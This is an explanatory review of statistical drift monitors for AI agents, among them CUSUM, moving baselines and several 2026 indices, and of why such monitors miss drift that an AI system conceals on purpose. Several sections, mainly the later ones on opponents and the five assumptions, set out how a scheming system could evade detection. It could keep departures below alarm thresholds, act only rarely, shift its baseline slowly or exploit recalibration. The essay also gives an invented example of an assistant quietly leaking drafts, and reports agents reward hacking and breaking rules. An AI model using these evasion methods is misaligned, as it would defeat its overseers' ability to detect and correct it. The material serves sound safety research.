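# Why drift monitors built for accidental departure fail against concealed strategic drift

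## What drift monitors measure and what concealed drift is

A drift monitor is a procedure that compares an AI system's measured behaviour with a record of its past or approved behaviour, and raises an alarm when the difference grows too large. Its statistical methods come from factory quality control, where inspectors used them to detect machines that had slipped out of adjustment. Unlike those machines, an AI system might respond to being monitored. If it pursued goals that its developers did not intend, and knew that its behaviour was being compared with a baseline, it could limit how far and how fast it departed from that baseline to avoid triggering the alarm. Researchers disagree about how useful an ordinary monitor is against such a system, and about what should supplement or replace it.

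### Why a deployed agent changes

An office assistant that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read files, search company records and send email. Engineers call it an agent because it works over many steps without a person directing each one. Even if its operator tested it before release and liked the results, the assistant may behave differently six months later for ordinary reasons. The model's maker may have updated the model. The assistant may have built up a memory of earlier jobs, or worked so long on one task that its first instructions are tens of thousands of words back. Employees may have begun to ask for things that nobody tried in testing.

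*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) points out that a change in an agent's context, tools, underlying model or surroundings can alter what it does. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) adds the slow turnover of users and of the documents a system searches. Machine-learning researchers have long studied "concept drift", usually meaning a change in the incoming data or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Agents need a broader definition, so drift here means any change over time, relative to a baseline, in how a system behaves or what it pursues.

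### Baselines, thresholds and errors

The baseline is the record of past or approved behaviour against which the operator compares later behaviour. The monitor computes a statistic from each stretch of new behaviour to summarise whatever the operator cares about, and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold.

Suppose an automatic checker reads the office assistant's outgoing messages and flags any that seem to break company policy. During the first approved months it flags 2 percent of messages a week, mostly by mistake, and the weekly figure typically differs from that average by half a percentage point (its standard deviation). The baseline includes both numbers. The spread matters because language models can respond differently to the same request, so some variation is not a sign of drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a 2026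 paper, suggests starting behavioural monitoring by running an agent through the same scenario repeatedly to learn how much its behaviour normally varies before treating any departure as drift.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a baseline to measure how far an agent departs from its goal. They put language models in charge of a simulated share portfolio with an instruction such as cutting carbon emissions. In the baseline run, the agent faced no pressure to act against that goal. In the test run, it received news stories and stakeholder emails that favoured profit. If the agent put 80 percent of its budget into shares that suited its goal in the first run and 60 percent in the second, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The score measures what the agent buys, and Arike and colleagues make no claim about its inner states. They speak of its "goals" because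 the word helps to predict its purchases.

A drift monitor can raise a false alarm, miss a change, or detect a change too late. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as a true detection if it comes within a set period after a change begins, and as a false alarm otherwise. If no alarm comes within that period, the monitor has missed the change. Neither error rate means much alone, because a monitor can catch every change by sounding at every step, or avoid all false alarms by never sounding. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) therefore calls for combining the measures.

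Raising a monitor's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, the average time from the start of a change to the alarm. Statisticians usually handle this trade-off by setting a minimum average time before a false alarm, written γ (gamma), and then looking for the shortest delay that meets it. For an operator who takes weekly readings and can tolerate one needless investigation every two years, γ is about 100 readings.

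A monitor can take a long time to detect drift even when it works as intended. In an experiment from *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a language model answered a stream of questions that grew harder from step 200. Its true error risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The paper's method raised an alarm about 220 steps later, at around step 500, and an older method took about 30 steps more. The new method also kept its false-alarm rate below the 15 percent target throughout.

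### Two common designs

The simpler design compares a window of reference behaviour with a window of the most recent behaviour, and the monitor raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would readily explain. For the office assistant, the operator might compare the flagged share over the last four weeks with the share over the first twelve. Many detectors of this type track a model's error rate. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) describes one that tests whether the proportion of errors in the latest window differs from the proportion in the whole record.

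According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), large windows can give more accurate results but may miss rapid changes, while small windows catch sudden changes but can overlook gradual ones. Some methods therefore lengthen the window while the data look steady and shorten it after a change.

The operator must also decide whether the reference window is fixed or moves over time. Helm and colleagues simulated five agents that answered questions and learned from one another while some of the correct answers kept changing. Their monitor calculated the average and spread of a behavioural score over a reference window and raised an alarm when a new score was too many standard deviations from that average. When the window was fixed at steps 100 to 300, the alarm went off repeatedly, although the agents were only adjusting to the changing answers. When the window always covered the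 latest 200 steps, the alarm limits moved with the agents' scores, which stayed mostly within them.

The second design adds up small deviations over time. Its name is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and the statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. It keeps a running total S(n), which starts at zero and changes with each new reading x(n):

S(n) = max(0, S(n−1) + x(n) − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when S(n) reaches a threshold h. A reading is the latest measurement on a standard scale: subtract the baseline average, then divide by the baseline's standard deviation. In a normal week readings scatter around zero. The allowance k comes off every reading, so that ordinary scatter tends to pull the total down, and the maximum with zero stops a run of good weeks from building up credit against later bad ones. (This version looks only for increases; a second total, with the signs reversed,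 looks for decreases.)

Let k = 0.5 and h = 4, and let the office assistant produce these six weeks:

| Week | Messages flagged | Reading x(n) | x(n) − k | Total S(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10% | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.70% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.55% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.90% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.45% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 2.95% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

In the first week the sum comes to −0.3, and the total stays at zero. After that every reading exceeds the allowance, and in the sixth week the total passes 4 and the alarm sounds. A rule that required a single reading two standard deviations above average would not have raised an alarm in any of the six weeks, because no reading reaches 2.

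The choice of k depends on the size of change the operator wants to catch. The manual for the statistics program JMP gives the default as half the shift to be detected. To see why, suppose readings follow a bell curve with average 0 before the change and average δ after it, with the same spread. The logarithm of the ratio of a reading x's probability after the change to its probability before is then δ(x − δ/2). This is positive when x is above δ/2, where the reading fits the changed state better, and negative when x is below. Subtracting k = δ/2 from each reading therefore makes each step of the total proportional to the evidence for a change. With k = 0.5, the monitor suits a shift of one standard deviation. After such a shift, the total climbs by 0.5 a week on average and takes roughly eight weeks to get from 0 to 4. Under certain conditions, no rule with the same limit on false alarms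 has a shorter worst-case delay, which is a large part of CUSUM's appeal.

### Accidental and concealed drift

Drift is accidental when its size, timing and form do not depend on the monitor. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) documents a case that closely fits the office assistant. The assistant has a standing rule never to email anyone outside the company. Early in a session, an employee asks it to send a contract to an outside lawyer, and it refuses. When the record of the session grows too long, the surrounding software replaces the older part with a short summary that keeps the state of the task but omits the rule. When it gets the same request again, the assistant sends the contract.

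Chen ran seven models through 1,323 episodes of this type. No model broke the rule when it was in full view. After one round of summarising, they broke it in 30 percent of cases, ranging from 0 for one model to 59 percent for two others. Most of this happened because the summaries left out the rule. One model broke the rule in 60 percent of cases when its summary lacked it, and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary. Violations also rose from 7 to 28 percent as the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15. The extent of this drift therefore depends on how the software condenses old text, not on whether anyone is counting flagged messages.

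Accidental drift can also spread from one agent to the next through the first agent's record. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the share-trading experiment with models from 2025, and nearly all of them kept to their goal for 30 steps under pressure. Several strayed, however, when they took over a portfolio from an older model that had already strayed. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this inherited drift across the settings.

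Concealed strategic drift is drift that the system shapes to avoid triggering the monitor. In an invented example, the same assistant has come to favour an outside supplier, a goal that nobody gave it, and has begun passing that supplier confidential drafts. It knows that the checker flags about 2 percent of its messages in a normal week and that the operator keeps a running total of any excess. It therefore limits how much it passes on so that the flagged share stays within its usual variation, and the running total stays near zero while the company loses documents.

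This would be an instance of scheming, which means pursuing goals the developers did not intend while hiding this from them. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) count a system as scheming only if it has objectives other than the intended ones, actively conceals them, and plans over several steps instead of just reacting. Earlier writers used the word only for a strategy that a system follows during training, but Balesni and colleagues deliberately extended it to systems already in use. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, also treats concealment as essential, and classes misaligned behaviour that a system does not hide as "scheming-related" at most. A system can scheme without drifting, however, for example by secretly leaking documents at a steady rate from its first day.

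Drift can also be hard to detect even when no one is hiding it. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the quality of a model's reasoning can start to decline at the first turn of a long conversation, so any reference period taken from that conversation already contains part of the decline. Even in versions of the experiment without this background decline, detection rules tuned on one model transferred badly to two others. A CUSUM rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A threshold rule on a different score caught 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations where nothing had changed.

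The two cases differ in how the drift would respond to a different monitor. If the operator lowered the threshold or had the checker look for something else, the reasoning in those conversations would decline as before, and better statistics might catch it. The assistant with the favoured supplier would adjust what it sent if it learned of the change.

People who run AI systems already treat drift and deception as separate monitoring problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of three workshops on monitoring that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025, together with a review of 87 papers. It lists drift detection among the difficulties of checking that a system still works, alongside questions about how to set baselines and thresholds. It lists the detection of deceptive behaviour under security, where one participant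 asked whether a model might be trying to subvert the monitoring it was under.

### What an ordinary monitor assumes

An ordinary monitor of either design depends on five assumptions. They hold reasonably well for accidental drift, but an opponent could try to make each of them false.

1. The change does not depend on the monitor. In the standard mathematical model, readings follow one probability distribution up to an unknown moment and another one afterwards. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, note that classical analyses of CUSUM take the second distribution as fixed, whatever false-alarm budget γ the operator has chosen.

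2. The change is large enough, or lasts long enough, to show. With k = 0.5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation reaches the threshold in about eight readings on average. A shift of half a standard deviation gives the total no upward trend, and the alarm then has to wait for a run of high readings.

3. The baseline is sound. The operator takes the reference period as a sample of acceptable behaviour; Helm and colleagues describe the observations in their reference window as "presumed to be in-control". If the window moves, the presumption has to hold afresh for each new stretch of data.

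4. The measured quantity tracks the one that matters. The office monitor counts flagged messages, while the company cares about leaks. Some such substitute is usually necessary, because correct answers against which to score a deployed system often arrive late, cost too much or do not exist, as the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed makes plain.

5. Behaviour is the same when checked and unchecked. Few operators examine everything an agent does. They read a sample of its sessions, or put a standard set of questions to it at intervals, and take the result as evidence about all the rest.

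## The case for statistical drift monitors

Much of the drift that researchers have recorded in AI agents would have happened in the same way with no monitor running, as statistical monitoring assumes. Supporters of this approach build on that evidence, adding that the checks require few resources, that they work without any theory of the system's goals, and that an operator can state how often they will be wrong.

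Xie, a statistician, makes the general argument for statistical drift monitors. The operator can monitor any of several scores, such as how often the system refuses a request or how often users correct it. The aim is to detect changes in behaviour rather than to judge individual answers. The operator can respond to an alarm without knowing its cause, by recalibrating the system, calling in a reviewer or suspending a feature. Xie would base the score on the visible record first, because internal representations differ between models and the operator may have no access to them. Xie's position paper reports no experiments, but the theory behind it is decades old and well developed.

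### The best rule against a fixed change

In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden framed the choice of an alarm rule as an optimisation problem, which Ramtin and colleagues restate. Readings follow a distribution q₀ before the change and q₁ after it. A rule's worst-case delay is its average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the run of readings that leaves the rule slowest to respond. Lorden's problem is to minimise this delay for a given false-alarm budget γ.

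George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is an exact solution to the problem if the readings are independent, the running total adds the logarithm of q₁(x)/q₀(x) for each reading x, and the threshold makes the average time to a false alarm equal to γ.

Lorden had already worked out roughly how long the worst-case delay is when γ is large:

delay ≈ log γ / D(q₁‖q₀)

D(q₁‖q₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions. It is the average, over readings from the changed system, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each reading is after the change than before. It measures the average evidence of the change in a single reading, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The running total must reach about log γ units of evidence, and each reading after the change adds D units on average.

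For two bell curves with the same spread, whose averages lie δ standard deviations apart, D equals δ²/2. The formula then gives these delays, in readings:

| Shift (δ) | D | γ = 100 | γ = 1,000 | γ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 37 | 55 | 74 |

The figures are approximate, because the formula becomes exact only as γ grows without limit, but they still show why statisticians like the method. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer only doubles the delay. The size of the shift matters much more, since halving it quadruples the delay.

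The theorem assumes that the operator knows q₁ in advance and has tuned the monitor to it. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when an agent should stop reusing stored reasoning, reviews what happens when the monitor is wrongly tuned. If the total tends downward after the change, a case that earlier analyses often ruled out by assumption, the delay can exceed the average time to a false alarm, and an alarm then carries little information. The delay can also grow far faster than log γ if an opponent chooses q₁ with γ in mind.

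Where its assumptions hold, the theory gives engineers a lower bound on detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies it within a single answer from a language model, to detect the point at which the model starts to state something false. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the paper puts the shortest achievable delay at about 1.3 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A CUSUM with a learned score took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the onsets it caught, against 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate. The CUSUM is still well short of the limit, but the size of the gap is known, which is rare in the evaluation of AI systems.

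### Goal drift in trading agents

Most work on how agents lose track of a goal starts from the share-trading experiments of Arike and colleagues, who state explicitly that they study unintentional drift. In the version with outside pressure, the agent trades for 30 simulated quarters while receiving unwelcome news and emails, along with distracting technical questions. Once it begins to stray, it also receives articles that praise the new direction. No message explicitly tells it to change its goal. Arike and colleagues ran four models, each with 20 random seeds, and averaged the drift scores.

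When the instructions only stated the goal, every model drifted. On a scale where 1 is the most drift possible, agents told to maximise profit and pressed to care about emissions scored between 0.51 and 0.93, while agents told to cut emissions and pressed to seek profit scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agent more firmly to pursue its one goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case.

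A harder version first gave the agent a temporary goal of building up the fund's profits. The agent had to notice when the fund reached a target and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs, including those with 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of earlier trading. Agents generally strayed further by failing to sell old shares than by buying the wrong new ones, so a monitor that counted only purchases would have understated the drift.

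To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the whole temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, which suggests that length alone did not cause it. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier responses with random strings, drift rose with the number of such responses. They attribute the drift to agents copying the pattern of behaviour already in their context. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, so they call the evidence suggestive. If they are right, this kind of drift does not depend on whether anyone is measuring it.

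The agents did not hide their drift either. At the end of each run in the hardest setting, Arike and colleagues asked the agent which goal it was following. The models with high drift scores also named a wrong goal most often.

Menon and colleagues found that the drift newer models inherited varied greatly by model. They let GPT-4o mini stray from its goal for 30 steps, then had another model continue from its transcript for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it. In the version where a temporary goal lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably got back to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable shares they already held.

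Small differences in the set-up had large effects. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when its instructions said that the budget included shares already in the portfolio. In a second simulation, agents had to order an emergency-room queue with insured patients first, under pressure to go by medical need instead. The drift score was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order, out of all the pairs that could have been. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after taking over a queue from a drifting agent. Menon and colleagues also found that a model's score on a test of putting an operator's instructions above a user's did not predict whether it would drift. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on that test and drifted anyway.

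These results show that accidental drift exists, and even researchers with full access to the transcripts could not predict which agent would drift in which setting. An operator in the same position has good reason to measure behaviour directly, and Menon and colleagues advise close monitoring of what agents carry over from earlier work.

An even simpler cause of some drift is a missing component. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, kept an agent's plan in an outside store that ordinary code consulted. The agent never abandoned its plan while the store was on, but with the store off it abandoned the plan it would otherwise have followed at essentially every step. The result comes from one game and very few runs, but a drift monitor should reveal this kind of fault.

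### Cheating that spreads between agents

Drift can also build up across a group of agents, and the group's average may show it even when no single agent looks unusual. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

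When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated, typically by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid then let agents read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the file showed a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent when the file held only honest work. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

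To test how far cheating spreads from one agent, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the other agents, 11 percent cheated in the first round after that and 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, while those with none cheated 2 percent of the time. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of agents cheating after three rounds was 12 percent.

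A rise from 11 to 30 percent is easy to detect. Suppose an operator checks 100 submissions a round and takes the 7 percent for lone agents as the baseline. Chance would then move the figure by about 2.6 percentage points (one standard deviation). The first round lies about 1.6 standard deviations above the baseline, which would not alarm many operators. The last lies about 9 above it. (Neighbours copy one another, so the submissions are not truly independent and the real margin is smaller.)

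The experiments also show why an operator would want to track the rate of cheating as well as stop individual cheats. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that next saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

Vaid's agents broke a rule they had been given, but they did it openly, in code that anyone could read. They exploited the faulty test, and a separate detector that played no part in the task counted their cheats. After an early revision, language models reread the submissions that this detector flagged in the next six experiments and confirmed at least 99 percent as cheats. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, so a baseline from one kind of task may not suit another. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it remains unclear how often cheating starts to spread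 by itself in real use.

All of these studies count departures that someone was able to measure. They show that unintended drift is common enough to justify a monitor, but they cannot show that concealed drift is rare, because successfully concealed drift would not have been counted.

### What current monitors for agents measure

Researchers proposed several drift monitors for AI agents in 2026. They differ mainly in which aspects of behaviour they measure and how carefully they set the threshold.

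In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measure drift in a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in meaning (weight 0.38), the statistical distribution of outputs (0.29), structure and formatting (0.21), and vocabulary (0.12). They fitted the weights to human judgements of which answers had drifted and set the alarm threshold at 0.44. In a test of Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful answering, the index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35.

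On the truthfulness tasks, the model nevertheless broke its rules 170 times, and more than half of these violations were fabrications. An average below the threshold therefore did not rule out a good deal of unwanted behaviour. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks on which the model's answers settled (27.5 and 91.5 percent) and for the size of the calibration set (6 and 18 tasks), so its threshold deserves little confidence.

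*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) puts more weight on the path an agent takes. Its Agent Stability Index has 12 components, including how often the agent uses each tool, how many edits would turn one sequence of tool calls into another, how similar its chains of reasoning are, and how often agents agree with each other. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The monitor raises an alarm when the index, which runs from 0 to 1, stays below 0.75 for three successive windows of 50 interactions. Rath simulated 847 workflows instead of running real agents, so the paper's drift rates follow from the simulation's assumptions.

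In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) imagine an agent that still approves 73 percent of credit applications, but for different reasons than before. A monitor of the approval rate would not detect the change. They therefore monitor the agent's reasoning as well, converting its text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For the riskiest agents, the baseline is the average embedding of at least 500 approved examples. The monitor measures the angle between this baseline and the average of the latest 100 examples. If the angle moderately exceeds the threshold, a human reviews the case. If the excess is large or persistent, the agent is taken out of service. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that written reasoning does not always accurately reflect how a model reached its answer.

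They set the threshold so that the monitor should flag an unchanged agent only 5 percent of the time. They repeatedly draw a mock baseline of 500 and a mock recent window of 100 from the approved examples, and record the distance between them. After 1,000 draws, they place the threshold at the distance that only 5 percent of the mock comparisons exceed. A common shortcut, splitting the 500 examples into two halves and comparing those, gets the error rate wrong. Averages of 250 examples vary less than averages of 100, so the shortcut makes the threshold too low, and in their simulation it flagged unchanged agents about 90 percent of the time. With the corrected threshold, the monitor flagged all seven agents to which they had added drift and none of the ten others. However, they used artificial vectors throughout, and the drift they added was large.

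*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports the most extensive test on working agents, with 2,823 recorded runs. At each step the software logs what the agent wrote, how uncertain the model was about its words, and which tools the agent used. A small predictor, fitted only to healthy runs, forecasts the next set of measurements, and a CUSUM adds up the forecast errors. Dubey limits false alarms by the share of runs that trigger one rather than by the average time between them, and sets the threshold at the level that 5 percent of healthy runs exceed.

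The calculation takes less than a millisecond per step and uses much less compute than the usual alternative, in which a second language model judges every step. The monitor detected between 66 and 86 percent of runs with goal drift in four of the five collections that contained any, but at most 20 percent of cases in which an agent had merely been given the wrong document.

The stated error rate held only for the system on which Dubey had calibrated the monitor. When the monitor was calibrated on one model and used on another, with the same tasks and tools, it did no better than chance at telling failing runs from healthy ones and raised false alarms on 75 percent of the healthy ones. Recalibrating it on the new model restored most of its accuracy. In a collection of other researchers' runs, it detected 4.8 percent of failures at the 5 percent budget. Most of those failures ended within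 three steps of their onset, too soon for a running total to build up. When at least nine steps remained after onset, the monitor caught about half.

Simple rule-based checks sometimes did better than statistical monitors. Dubey had a program recompute each agent's stated total from the data it had received. This caught 60 percent of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, whereas the statistical monitor caught 54 percent and raised false alarms on 17 percent of healthy runs. Statistical monitoring did even worse in one experiment in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, where no version of the monitor detected more than 7 percent of the changes with false alarms held to 5 percent. The optimality theorem compares rules that receive the same readings, so it is no help to an operator whose readings barely change when the system does.

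### Tests with an evasive system

None of these indices was tested on an AI system that was trying to stay below the alarm threshold. Sahoo and colleagues let a model revise its answers, but it had no reason to conceal anything. Rath, Dubey, and Narayanan and Nagaraj used simulated drift, failures they had introduced themselves or, in some of Dubey's runs, failures that arose by chance. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a detector for agents that slip out of their assigned character, was tested on 100 prompts written by hand. In *DriftGuard* (2026), the adversary is someone who plants a misleading entry in the agent's memory, not the agent itself. Narayanan and Nagaraj list deliberate evasion as an open problem and write that an adversary who knew the baseline might craft inputs that change what an agent does while keeping the measured distance under the threshold.

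Helm and colleagues came closest to such a test when they simulated five agents that learn from one another. From step 400, one agent began to answer some of the others' questions with a meaningless stock phrase, and the share of such answers rose to 75 percent. When the rise took 10 steps, a monitor with a moving reference window raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the alarm limits moved with the behaviour and most readings stayed inside them, although the other agents' accuracy settled lower than after the sudden attack. Helm and colleagues fixed the schedule beforehand, so even the slow agent was not responding to the monitor.

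## The case that a monitor must assume an opponent

Spammers have long adapted to the filters meant to stop them. Early filters learned which words were typical of junk email, and they worked well until spammers padded their messages with innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. When engineers updated the filters to recognise these tricks, spammers found new ones. Security researchers concluded from such contests that if the party under observation may know about a monitor, the monitor should be judged by what it catches in the worst case, when that party has picked the behaviour that is hardest to detect.

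Suppose the office assistant could leak documents in three patterns, which its monitor would detect with probabilities of 95, 60 and 7 percent. If accidents produced the three patterns equally often, the monitor would catch 54 percent of them. A system that knew these figures and wanted to leak unnoticed would use the 7 percent pattern every time. The monitor's guaranteed detection probability, meaning its chance of detecting a leak when an opponent picks the hardest pattern to detect, is therefore 7 percent. Better statistical methods that raised the 95 percent to 99 would catch more accidents, but the guaranteed probability would still be 7 percent.

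### How the idea developed

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game in which one player chooses a rule for sorting messages and the other alters malicious messages to get past it. The second player incurs a penalty for each alteration, because a spammer gains nothing from a message so altered that it no longer sells the product. In the paper's experiments, a filter designed around the spammer's best reply could do far better than a standard one. The paper also explained that existing methods for handling concept drift did not solve the problem because they let the data change over time but did not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself".

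Two years later, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) examined systems that keep learning from new data after release. Such a system changes by design, so an opponent who supplies some of the data may be able to influence how it changes, and gradual influence may be hard to detect. *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) used the term "adversarial drift", which later writers adopted.

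Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) brought the idea to drift detectors in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*. In their account, adversarial drift comes only from the malicious part of the data, and the opponent behind it always aims to make the deployed classifier fail. The opponent studies that classifier before acting, so the same opponent would cause different drift against a different classifier. Most drift detectors don't account for this connection and treat drift as a harmless change that retraining can fix. Sethi and Kantardzic knew of only two earlier papers that described drift as a function of the classifier, one by Barreno and colleagues and one by Kantchelian and colleagues, although Dalvi and colleagues had made much the same point in 2004.

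A detector should be judged by its worst case rather than its average performance. According to Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, experiments cannot establish that a detector is secure, because security also concerns events that "potentially may happen". An average detection rate assumes that each kind of drift occurs with some frequency. This is roughly true of accidents, but an opponent can choose the same unlikely pattern every time.

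Kloft and Laskov also assume that the opponent knows the algorithm and even the current state of the trained detector. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a security device must not depend on keeping its workings secret.

### Safety cases about scheming

Some AI safety researchers now apply the same standard to scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular use. Balesni and colleagues sketch how a developer could write one about scheming, and they break the risk down as follows:

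P(scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome follows, if it schemes)

The developer can argue that any of these factors is low. Tests may show that the system cannot do the reasoning that scheming requires. Evidence about its goals or training may suggest that it would not scheme, although Balesni and colleagues think this science is too immature to support a safety case on its own. Or the developer can argue that a scheming system would do no serious harm, because it lacks the ability or because monitors and other controls would stop it.

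A drift monitor belongs to the argument about controls, which concerns the probability of harm *if the system schemes*. A record of catching faulty updates and forgotten instructions provides little evidence about that probability. Balesni and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that the controls hold up against a system trying to subvert them. A developer can accept this demand without believing that the system is scheming, because the chance that it will scheme is a separate part of the calculation.

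To collect such evidence, one team designs the controls and a "red team" plays the scheming system. Balesni and colleagues work through an invented case in which an agent prepares training data for other models and might corrupt it. The company first uses a weaker but more trustworthy model as the monitor, which sends the most suspicious 0.5 percent of outputs to human reviewers. The red team shows that this monitor often misses subtle sabotage. After a second design also fails, the company arrives at one that misses 1 percent of attacks. The reviewers overlook 0.5 percent of the attacks that reach them, so about 1.5 percent go undetected (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005). The agent fails at half of those, which leaves a success rate of about 0.75 percent. These figures are made up, but a real estimate would also come from attempts to defeat the particular controls in use.

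If the AI system is better at subverting controls than the red team imitating it, such a figure is weak evidence that the controls would stop the system. In 2024 Balesni and colleagues saw some reasons to think the red team would be better. For example, it could learn from failed attempts, while a system caught once would probably not get many more. But they knew of no reliable way to demonstrate the red team's advantage, and doubted whether it could hold for sufficiently capable systems. They also warned that a system might learn about the controls while in use and adapt to them.

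### The five assumptions with an opponent

Accidental drift may break one of the five assumptions behind an ordinary monitor by chance, but a strategic system would have a reason to look for whichever is easiest to break.

The most basic assumption is that the drift does not depend on the monitor. This holds when the office assistant forgets its rule about outside email, so the operator can calculate how much more of that drift a lower alarm threshold would catch. If a strategic system learned of the lower threshold and kept its departures below it, the calculation would overstate the benefit.

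All this assumes that the system knows or can guess a good deal about the monitor. Balesni and colleagues suggest keeping the details of controls secret and preventing copies of a system from sharing what they learn about those controls. Fooling one safeguard also doesn't guarantee fooling another. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that changes which help malware get past a classifier can make it more conspicuous to a drift detector running alongside.

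An ordinary monitor also can detect a change only if it is large or lasting. Accidental drift often is, as the cheating in Vaid's networks was, because nothing limits it. A strategic system could keep its drift below the size at which a CUSUM total begins to climb.

It could also depart rarely. Balesni and colleagues describe a system that acts on only one in 10,000 good opportunities to pursue its own goals. A test with 1,000 such opportunities would have slightly less than a 10 percent chance of containing even one departure, while a deployment with a million would contain about 100. If one extra message in 10,000 set off the office assistant's checker, the flagged share would rise from 2 to 2.01 percent, or one-fiftieth of a standard deviation.

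How much this matters depends on how much harm a single departure can do. One leaked draft in 10,000 messages may do little harm. But Balesni and colleagues point out that a few consecutive actions could cause a catastrophe, for instance if an agent smuggled out the weights (the learned numbers) of a model able to develop biological weapons.

A monitor's baseline can go wrong by accident, as when a conversation starts to deteriorate before the reference period is over. A strategic system could also exploit a moving baseline by changing so slowly that each stretch of behaviour looked normal beside the one before. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, measured the effect of a similar gradual shift on a detector that learned what was normal from recent network traffic. The detector missed 4 percent of attacks when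 its training data was clean, and about half after the data had shifted slowly for three weeks.

Kloft and Laskov studied a detector that compares each new observation with the average of a fixed number of earlier ones. An unrestricted opponent can move that average as far as it likes, with effort that grows only in proportion to the distance. If the opponent supplies no more than a set share of the data, there is an upper bound on how far the average can move. That bound offers little protection when the baseline is an agent's own recent behaviour, because the agent then supplies all of the data, so the operator would need a baseline that the agent cannot influence.

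Alarms can corrupt a baseline too. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, observe that existing detectors cannot tell a real change from a staged one, and that a staged change can make a learning system adapt to false data. Recalibration, which Xie recommends as one response to an alarm, carries a similar risk, because if the operator recalibrates without finding the cause, the new behaviour becomes part of the baseline.

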